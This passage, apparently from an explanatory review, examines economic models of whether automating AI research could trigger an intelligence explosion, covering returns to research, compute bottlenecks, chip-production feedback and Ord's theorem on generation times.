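With his estimate of *k* = 1.31, every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. In METR's sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of working time, so a four-hour horizon leaves that share of the work to people. On the fitted curve, an eight-hour horizon leaves about 30% and a 16-hour horizon about 12%.

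Extending the curve gives an implausible answer. At METR's latest time horizon of 27 hours, people would have only about 6% of the work left. Yet in OpenAI's November count, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The second assumption is an obvious possible cause, because a system by definition fails half of the tasks that are as long as its time horizon, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research.

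This does limited damage to the estimate, which uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks. If horizons in real research are always a tenth as long as METR's, they still double equally often. But they would be in the range below four hours, where *k* appears to be lower. The value of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks. Including tasks down to two hours lowers it to 0.73, and including tasks down to one hour lowers it to 0.52, at which each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. A true Pareto tail would give about the same *k* wherever the fit began. With the lowest of these values, the capability return is still about 1.4, so this weakness alone doesn't reverse the result.

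### The estimates, and why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07.

The calculation of the capability return starts from time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which this thought experiment holds fixed. Multiplying the software part of the growth rate by *k* gives the continuous rate at which software progress shrinks the human-only share, 1.16 a year. Dividing that by 1 − *σ*, or 0.39, and then by staff growth gives a return of 3.45. Each doubling of research effort to date therefore raises the cap set by human tasks about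 11-fold, when twofold would be enough. Actual research effort rises with the cap only if there is enough AI labour.

Both central estimates exceed 1, but their 95% ranges run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges based on the published evidence:

| | Efficiency return above 1 | Efficiency return below 1 |
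|---|---|---|
| Capability return above 1 | 49% | 37% |
| Capability return below 1 | 7% | 7% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli declines to call this the probability of an explosion, because the draws come from ranges that he chose to span the evidence. Even if one takes the model literally, the data are too noisy to give a precise probability, and they describe past rather than present AI development.

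The central efficiency return is fragile. It pools four estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Half the weight goes to the highest, which comes from the falling cost of running open AI models and is closest to the quantity being modelled. If all four had equal weight, the return would be 0.92, on the other side of the threshold. It would fall to 0.8 if research inputs included computing power for experiments as well as staff.

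A return of 1.07 would also make the explosion very gradual. If *λ* is 1 and efficiency limits progress, each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the last. A thousandfold improvement then takes 8.2 initial doubling times, compared with 10 under exponential growth, and the singularity comes after about 23. For planning over a few years, it hardly matters whether the true return is 1.07 or 0.99.

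The comparison between the two returns is more robust, as efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws. The growth rate of efficiency also contributes the most uncertainty. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. So if the model is roughly right, the best way to narrow the dispute is to measure how fast the leading AI models are getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

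### Growth spurts

The conditions above describe the long run, and growth may accelerate for a while even if they are not met. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help more with some parts of model training than with others, which would cause temporary "growth spurts". One cause is the bottleneck in their two-algorithm example, where AI improves one algorithm until the other uses nearly all the computing power.

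The other cause is a low limit on improvement. If a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip, runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Even if all of AI development ran on that one kernel, the gain would equal only about nine months of efficiency progress at the recent rate. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

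Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. An AI company whose software progress accelerated would therefore need to know which algorithms were improving to judge whether the acceleration would last.

### Picking the low apples first

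In the task model, the same tasks come up again in every period. An improvement to an algorithm, however, is something that researchers find once. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such improvements to apples on a tree. AI agents pick quickly and cheaply but reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is

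*q* · e<sup>−*H*−*G*</sup> + (1 − *q*) · e<sup>−*H*</sup>

where *q* is the share within the agents' reach, *H* is the search effort of people and *G* that of agents. The first term counts the low apples, which both can find, and the second counts the high ones.

Suppose the agents can reach 60% of the apples, each million dollars spent on people adds 1 to *H*, and each million spent on agents adds 5 to *G*.

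| Budget | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agents only |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 82% | 62% |
| $500,000 | 61% | 45% |
| $900,000 | 41% | 41% |
| $2 million | 14% | 40% |

The agents are far ahead of people at first, but the two are level at $900,000, and after that the agents stop improving. Cunningham and Shetty use this crossing point to measure an agent's ability. By that measure, one team of agents may equal one team of people, but the equality does not hold when the number of teams doubles on both sides. From what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, they estimate that agents in March 2026 contributed the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied algorithm.

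The best plan is to start with agents and switch to people when an extra dollar spent on either removes the same number of apples. In this example the switch comes after about $360,000 has been spent and half the apples are gone. From then on, people remove the remaining apples at the same percentage rate as they would have without AI. The agents provide a one-time saving of about $330,000, and each new generation of agents with a longer reach brings another one-time gain. If new generations arrive often enough, these gains may look like smooth, faster progress.

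Some of the evidence fits this picture. In a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, people cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human invention, an optimiser called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming tricks and cut it by about 1% each. But these examples date from early 2026 or before, and METR's longest measured time horizon has roughly doubled since then, so they show only what agents could not do at that time.

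Cunningham and Shetty also add a feedback loop in which the apples picked so far determine how high the next generation of agents can reach. Progress then continues without people if apples are dense enough just above the agents' current reach. In terms of time horizons, each doubling of the agents' horizon has to improve AI research enough that the next generation gains more than one doubling. A sparse stretch of the tree could therefore stall the loop, even with plenty of apples higher up, until people picked enough of them to get the agents past it.

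Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model assumes that agents are plentiful but limited by their reach, whereas in Tadepalli's estimates the amount of AI labour is the more likely limit. An AI company could test which limit applies by doubling the number of agents on a research problem while keeping the same AI model. If progress barely increases and experiments are not the bottleneck, the agents are limited by their reach.

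### Helpers, better judgment and new tasks

Neither of these models includes computing power for experiments, a shortage of which could slow research whether people or AI systems do it. Both also treat an AI system as either able or unable to do a piece of work alone, so they omit much of AI's current contribution, which is helping people work faster. Cunningham and Shetty leave this out because they expect replacing people to matter more in the long run, though they aren't sure that it does yet.

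Tadepalli's model still has the problem of the students and the expert within each task, because it treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Enough mediocre judgments about which research direction to pursue equal an excellent one, and an AI system with better judgment than any person counts only as a larger supply of ordinary judgment. The model therefore can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment, which some forecasters expect. It also isn't suited to full automation, because if AI learned the last human tasks, the cap would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain.

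The list of tasks is also fixed, although automation can create new work for people. Aghion and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, so the automated share stays constant. The code-review bottleneck at Anthropic suggests that AI research could turn out this way. If every gain in capability created as much work for people as it removed, time horizons could keep doubling while people kept the same share of the research, and the capability return would be close to zero instead of 3.45.

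## Including computing power, chips and the economy

The models so far treat computing power mainly as a source of AI labour. AI companies also need it to train new AI systems and to run experiments, so research could slow for lack of chips even if AI did all the thinking.

Cunningham and colleagues give each use of compute its own variable because each enters the feedback loop at a different point. *Training compute* raises the capability of the model that the company will release. *Inference compute* runs finished models, including those that work as researchers. *Experimental compute* is used to test ideas, mostly in training runs whose models never become products. By one estimate they cite, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. No public figures show how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers.

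Once AI systems match human experts at research, AI researchers probably won't be scarce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than current AI, and that OpenAI uses all its inference compute for research. But even a thousandth of the central figure would be 20,000 researchers. It is less clear whether they could run enough experiments to be useful.

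### The bottleneck objection

Machine learning researchers usually have to try an idea to find out whether it works. Automated researchers could design experiments that waste little computing power, but those savings have a limit. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down, however many automated researchers there were.

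Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts this objection into the constant-elasticity formula, with thinking and computing power as the two inputs. If both have equal weight, the pace of research is

pace = [½ · *K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½ · *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

where *K* is computing power, *L* is the amount of thinking and both start at 1. Take *σ* = 0.83, which makes *ρ* equal to −0.2. As *L* grows without limit, *L*<sup>−0.2</sup> shrinks to zero and leaves (½)<sup>−5</sup>, or 32. So even unlimited AI labour makes research at most 32 times as fast. The table compares this case with a lower elasticity and with an elasticity of exactly 1, where the cap disappears.

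| Thinking, as a multiple of the starting level | Pace at *σ* = 0.71 | At *σ* = 0.83 | At *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The column for 0.71 is close to Epoch AI's version of the objection. Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing and concluded that any software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought could not work out where the "tenfold" came from, since the formula limits the speed of improvement but not the total.

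A short calculation gives a similar answer. With *K* fixed at 1, a 1% rise in thinking raises research effort by *s*%, where *s* = *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>/(1 + *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>). The value of *s* starts at 0.5 and falls as thinking becomes more plentiful. Growth accelerates only while *r* · *s* is above 1, where *r* is the return to all research effort, including experiments. If *r* is 3, which is generous, acceleration stops when *s* falls to one-third. This happens after thinking has increased 5.7-fold if *σ* = 0.71, or 32-fold if *σ* = 0.83. If *r* is 2 or less, acceleration never starts.

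So the cap of 32 makes the objection look weaker than it is. Acceleration ends well before research reaches its top speed. At *σ* = 0.83 and *r* = 3, it ends when research is only about four times as fast as it was originally. A company that suddenly had a thousand times as much thinking would still get a tenfold speed-up, but its research would not accelerate afterwards.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

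Elasticities from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research, and only one study has tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) first derive the conditions for an explosion, assuming that AI can replace human researchers completely and the stock of chips is fixed. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion needs the familiar condition, *λ* > *β*. If *σ* is exactly 1, it needs *λ* times the weight on thinking to exceed *β*. If *σ* is below 1, it needs *β* to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

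Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace thinking with computing, it should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. If it can't, the amount per employee should hardly change. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

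The first version of the model has two inputs, thinking and raw computing power. The estimate of *σ* is 2.58, so a 1% fall in the relative price of computing raised computing power per employee by about 2.6%. On this estimate, the inputs are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Training runs have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing has become cheaper. The estimate of *σ* in this version is −0.10. *σ* cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, more thinking is useless without more experiments.

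Neither estimate can settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training that year. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the estimates of *σ* if it stayed constant, because they depend only on changes over time. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the second estimate contains no information about what companies do when they can run more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

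The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, whereas the first estimate was above 1, and with equal weights it implies a cap of about 330. Using only the years from 2020 on gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Chan and colleagues, reviewing the question a year later, still call the evidence on computing power mixed.

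### Algorithms that work only at scale

A shortage of training compute could also hold research back. The idea of effective compute assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training models with old and new methods at several sizes.

Some improvements, such as the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training), seemed to matter equally at every size. But the effect of the most important improvement varied with size. This was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

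If this pattern continues up to the size of recent models, modern training methods are more than 20,000 times as efficient as the LSTM. Epoch AI notes that most of this gain comes from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers made each discovery once, and the benefit then grew as companies bought more chips. Someone measuring software progress during those years would have credited the rapid improvement to research.

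Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case, in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

for algorithms of quality *A* and training compute *T*. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. If real algorithms are anything like this, an army of AI researchers could make large discoveries that nobody could use yet. Estimates of the return to research from past data would also be too high, because they count the effect of buying chips as an effect of research.

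Researchers disagree about how much weight this deserves. Cunningham and colleagues write that the study shows "conclusively" that the usual assumption is wrong. Epoch AI is rightly more cautious, because the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations and the 20,000-fold figure is for 10<sup>23</sup>. The experiments also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most software progress. Capabilities kept improving in the year to February 2026 although training compute grew little, and better data explains that more easily than larger scale.

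Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. They had less reason to look for methods that work best with few chips, and nobody had much reason to look for methods that needed more chips than anyone owned. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would search in a different direction, which economists call *directed technical change*. Epoch AI suspects the missing methods are hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. That is a fair presumption, but it is weaker if companies have not been looking.

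### How AI might get round a shortage of chips

Forethought's main reply to the bottleneck objection is that better software reduces the computing power that research experiments need. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The amount of thinking and the number of experiments then both double, so research effort doubles too, whatever the value of *σ*. The condition for an explosion is again *r* > 1.

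The sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest models. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because the algorithms stretch the computing power for experiments and for the final model by the same factor. Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on the kind of explosion. In a labour explosion, the models under test stay equally capable, so testing them takes less and less computing power. If each generation has to be more capable than the last, the company needs tests near its new frontier, and the computing power needed for those tests doesn't fall.

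Much then depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu represent this by a multiplier *x*. If a test at one-thousandth of full size is good enough, *x* is 1,000. A constant *x* doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs, but if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, *x* would rise, which would have the same effect as adding chips. Researchers can already use very small models to predict the performance of large ones for some purposes, but not for others. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale" and then disappoint. Small tests can also miss methods that work on larger models. Training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason step by step, for example, would probably have been a waste of time.

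Forethought adds that, if the sceptic's argument were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply, yet measured algorithmic progress did not slow. This evidence would be close to decisive if the measurements were clean. But if part of the measured progress came from running old discoveries at larger scale, true progress may have slowed.

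Another reply is that manufacturing studies measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer. Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. That gain alone would slightly exceed the cap at *σ* = 0.71, although only eight people were asked, and they were guessing about something none of them had seen.

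The formula itself is also a weak point. Economists usually estimate *σ* from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and nobody has checked the formula over the millionfold range in the table above. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms redesign production around whichever input has become plentiful. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks, but that seems optimistic if they have to test the new methods with the same scarce chips.

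Forethought settles on a range of about 0.83 to 1 for *σ* and infers that computing power is unlikely to matter in the early stages. But the table shows a larger difference across that range than this inference suggests. A thousand times as much thinking makes research 10 times as fast at the bottom and 32 times as fast at the top.

The two sides disagree less in their estimates than in their arguments. Forethought gave a 10% to 40% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI, which leans towards strong bottlenecks, gave about 15%.

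### Letting the supply of chips grow

The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. AI may add to that growth by earning the money to buy chips, helping to design better ones, and eventually building and running the factories that make them.

Cunningham and colleagues model the first route as a loop in which more capable AI raises revenue, revenue pays for training compute, and training compute raises capability. They have not yet estimated the loop's strength, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. For this loop to sustain an acceleration on its own, each one-point rise in the Epoch index has to raise a company's budget by about 15%. The threshold is the same for research productivity, because they assume that training compute and algorithms affect capability equally strongly and set the return to research at 1. AI companies' revenue has been tripling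 each year while the index has risen by about 15 points a year, so revenue has grown by around 8% per point.

The effects of feedback loops add up, so this one can matter even though it is only about half as strong as it would need to be to cause acceleration on its own. Its 8% a point and the 9% reported for the research loop add up to roughly the threshold. This doesn't mean that acceleration is about to begin, because both figures attribute all the growth over a period to AI, and in any steadily growing system, figures obtained that way tend to add up to about the threshold. A better estimate would have to separate the effect of capability from everything else that raised revenue, such as customers getting used to the product.

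The link from revenue to chips is also loose. AI companies pay for most of their chips with investors' money, so their purchases depend more on investors' expectations than on revenue. Local opposition can also break the link. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Better chip design may be the stronger route. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from evidence that chip technology has recently doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. It cuts this figure to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60% of those inputs. It then doubles the figure to 6 because better chips allow more capable models as well as more copies, and lowers it to about 4 because the easy gains are running out. Some of these adjustments are little more than guesses, but even the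 lowest figure, 3, is far above the return of about 1 for software.

If robots can do all the work of building chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then raises the return above 1, unless raw materials become scarce. Forethought put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% from the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology included and 90% with chip production included as well. These estimates exclude the effects of regulation and deliberate slowdowns.

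### Automation thresholds in a whole economy

Davidson and colleagues combine these routes in one model, which includes software research, chip research, general research that raises productivity elsewhere, and an economy whose output pays for more of everything. Progress in one part helps the others. Better chips run more AI researchers, who improve software, and higher output pays for more chips.

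They find that automating only 13% of tasks everywhere is enough for an explosion, as is automating 17% in software and chip research together or 20% in chip research alone. A simplified version of the model with round numbers reproduces all three figures.

AI labour is the software level times the quality of chips times their number. Suppose it rises by 1%, and tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. A field of research in which AI does a share *f* of the tasks then gets *f*% more research effort, and in the long run its technology improves by *r* · *f*%, where *r* is the return to research in that field. Every improvement in software, chips or output feeds back into AI labour. If these improvements together raise AI labour by more than a further 1%, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes.

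1. *Chip research alone.* With a return of 5, the total is 5*f*. It exceeds 1 when *f* is above 1/5, or 20%.
2. *Software and chip research.* Software adds a return of 1, for a total of 6*f*. The threshold is 1/6, or 17%.
3. *Everywhere.* General research has a return of only about 0.3, according to the work of Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues on the falling productivity of research. Investment follows productivity and increases its effect on output by about half, to 0.45. AI that does a share *f* of ordinary production also raises output by *f*% directly, which adds 1. The total is 7.45*f*, and the threshold is 13%.

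The result comes mostly from chip research, which accounts for 5 of the 7.45. General research, which covers most of science and engineering, contributes very little. If the return in chip research were 3, the three thresholds would rise to 33%, 25% and 18%, still far below full automation.

By contrast, with a return of 1, research on software alone barely reaches the threshold, and only when AI does every task.

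Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, to estimate timing, which a threshold can't provide. When AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. In the sum above, fully automating software contributes 1, which is borderline on its own. The automation elsewhere adds 0.05 × 6.45, or 0.32, which is enough to make growth explosive.

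The six years depend on the strong assumptions that software research is completely automated, which has not happened, and that software can improve almost without limit. When AI does 5% of the tasks in chip research and the elasticity is 1, AI labour has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, about a million, to double the research effort there. Automation outside software research therefore contributes little until software has improved enormously, and a ceiling on software could stop the process before then.

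### The case for weak links

The low thresholds depend even more on the elasticity of 1. Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones both treat research tasks as complements, which puts a cap on research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, the cap is low:

| Share of tasks that AI does | Largest possible rise in research effort at *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 13% | 32% |
| 17% | 45% |
| 20% | 56% |

A rise of 56% in chip research would be welcome to chip makers, but it happens once and can't drive an explosion.

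The history of chip design seems to support the two Joneses. Chip designers have used computers for decades, and each generation of chips has made their design tools faster. If the elasticity were 1, chip research would explode as soon as computers did a fifth of it. Inputs other than labour receive a third of research spending, and computers are only part of that third, so chip research may never have reached the threshold. Still, the lack of any visible acceleration is hard to reconcile with a threshold as low as 20%.

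Davidson and colleagues reply that their result still holds with bottlenecks if automation keeps advancing fast enough. The cap rises whenever AI takes over another task, as in Tadepalli's model, and in chip research it wouldn't have to rise quickly. With a return of 5, research effort needs to grow by only 0.2% for each 1% improvement in chips. At *σ* = 0.5, a 0.1% fall in the human share of tasks is enough for that. So if AI labour is plentiful, chip research can sustain its own acceleration as long as each doubling in chip quality lets AI take over about 7% of the tasks that people still do.

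That is a much more plausible route to an explosion than automating 20% of the tasks and stopping. But the forecast then depends on how fast chip research is automated, and nobody has good data on that. Better chips also lead to more automation only if someone uses them to build AI systems that can do things the previous ones couldn't, and some of the remaining tasks are physical.

### When to hold computing power fixed

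Holding computing power fixed is the right choice for testing whether software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration. It is also reasonable for a forecast of a few months, because a company can use better software almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build. At the recent rate of growth, the world's AI computing capacity increases by about 35% in three months.

Over longer periods, assuming a fixed stock of chips becomes a serious error. The same rate gives a 3.3-fold increase in one year and a 36-fold increase in three. A model that takes five years to reach its dramatic phase on a fixed stock of chips therefore describes an unlikely situation, unless a war, a law or a shortage of electricity has stopped the supply. The modeller should add chips to the model, at first as an external trend and then, if the forecast runs long enough for AI to affect chip design or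 investment, as part of the feedback loop.

A company with a fixed number of chips can still change how it divides them. It could move computing power from customers to AI researchers, or postpone a large training run to make room for experiments. Such a change can speed up research suddenly, but only once. If experiments already use 90% of the computing power for research and development, adding the rest would give them only 11% more. Taking chips from customers could add more, but would reduce the revenue that pays for new chips.

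A model's parameters also have to match its assumption about computing power. Estimates of the return to research come from years in which computing power grew very fast, and some of the progress in those years depended on that growth. A modeller who fixes the supply of chips but keeps the historical return assumes that the same discoveries would have been as useful without the additional chips. It is safer to run the model again with a lower return. If the explosion disappears when *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the result depends on how much of past software progress was due to more chips. Larger versions of the LSTM experiments could help to measure this.

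## Limiting how fast the loop can turn

In Solomonoff's toy model, successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. The twentieth doubling takes about two minutes. In that time, AI researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. From then on growth is exponential, which removes the singularity but still allows 12 doublings a year, a 4,096-fold improvement. The tenth doubling ends only three and a half months after the date on which the original model reached infinity.

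| Shortest possible doubling | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | just under 4 years | under 4 years | under 4 years |
| One week | 4.0 years | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |
| One month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | 11.8 years |
| Three months | 5.3 years | 7.8 years | 27.8 years |
| Six months | 7 years | 12 years | 52 years |

The first thousandfold gain takes about as long with a limit of a month as with a limit of a week, but nearly twice as long with a limit of six months.

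Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a pair of equations rather than this simple series. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and *S* is yearly spending on artificial researchers:

d*c*/d*t* = *S* · *x*

d(log *x*)/d*t* = 0.173 · *c*

Money buys researchers, who make computing cheaper. With the constant set to 0.173, the original community halves the cost of computing every four years, so a community twice as large halves it every two. If a year's spending buys the equivalent of a tenth of the human community at the starting price, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, this takes about four and a half years, and with a tenth of the spending, about 21 and a half.

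Solomonoff predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, and did not take the infinity literally. In his equations, the community reaches that size about six weeks before it becomes infinite, when the cost of computing is halving every two weeks. His prediction changes little under a realistic limit. If the cost always takes at least a year to halve, the hundredfold growth takes about 14 years instead of 11.

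### How long one turn takes

Ord defines the *generation time* as the time one complete turn of the feedback loop takes, from an improvement in AI to the further improvement it helps produce. The continuous growth equations set this time to zero, which is sometimes harmless. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, but a listener hears a smooth howl. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

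Different loops have different generation times. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold is still using the same model.

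Training is probably the most important delay in the software loop. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months.

Companies chose those longer runs because they wanted more capable models, and they could choose differently. Suppose that training efficiency doubles with each generation, that the first run takes 100 days, and that training is the only delay. If a company uses the whole gain to shorten its runs, they take 100 days, then 50, then 25, and any number of generations fits within 200 days. If it uses half of each doubling (a factor of 1.41) to shorten the runs and the rest to improve the model, any number fits within 341 days. If it uses the whole gain to improve the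 model, every run takes 100 days, and the total time grows without limit.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that retraining would delay the explosion but not prevent it. If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other parameters are extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and more than seven months.

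A company might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility, but they say that nobody knows how far it can go and that direct evidence on time-consuming steps is lacking.

Release dates are a poor substitute for that evidence, because a company can start training one model before it has finished the last. It may release a model every two months even if each improvement takes six months to affect later research. Similarly, a family may have a new child every two years, but its generations are still about 30 years apart.

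### Ord's theorem

Ord gives an exact condition for a singularity when improvements arrive in steps. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up without limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop completes only finitely many turns before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make capability infinite. If the gains have a finite total, capability never exceeds its starting level plus that total, however many turns there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, the loop completes infinitely many turns by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

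Extra strength on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other. In these examples, capability starts at 2 and the first turn takes a month:

| Time each turn takes (months) | Change in capability per turn | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 … | squared: 4, 16, 256 … | no |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | doubled | no |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | plus 1 | yes, at month 2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | plus 1, plus 1/2, plus 1/4 … | no, it levels off at 4 |

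The loop in the first row produces a number with more than a thousand digits within a year but never reaches infinity. The loop in the third row adds only 1 per turn, but it does reach infinity because its turns become so short.

The first row also shows why generation time differs from doubling time. Each turn takes a month, but the first produces one doubling of capability, the second two and the third four. The doubling time therefore falls from a month to about two weeks, then to one week, and keeps falling towards zero. Someone who watched only the doubling time would expect a singularity. In Solomonoff's series the two times are equal because every turn produces exactly one doubling.

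Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the same borderline in a different way, by linking the world's knowledge *W* to computer speed *V*. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace and each addition multiplies speed by a constant factor, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, the model has a singularity.

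He thought the assumption that every discovery multiplies speed was "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. Growth is exponential if speed is only proportional to knowledge (*V* = *W*), but to his surprise, the singularity returns if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge (*V* = *W*²).

Ord's first condition explains the result. With *V* = *W*, successive units of knowledge take times of roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up without limit. With *V* = *W*², they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) locates the border between these cases more precisely, close to the *A* · log *A* equation that Kurzweil preferred. The border is in the same place for Ord's generation times, since times proportional to 1/(*n* · log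 *n*) shrink slightly too slowly to have a finite sum, but times proportional to 1/(*n* · (log *n*)²) shrink fast enough.

The theorem classifies growth by what happens after infinitely many turns, so it can be a poor guide to the growth people would see. Suppose the *n*th turn takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> months and adds 1/*n* to capability. Both of the theorem's conditions hold, and capability becomes infinite after about eight years and five months. But one month before that, after some 10<sup>200</sup> turns, capability has risen by only about 461.

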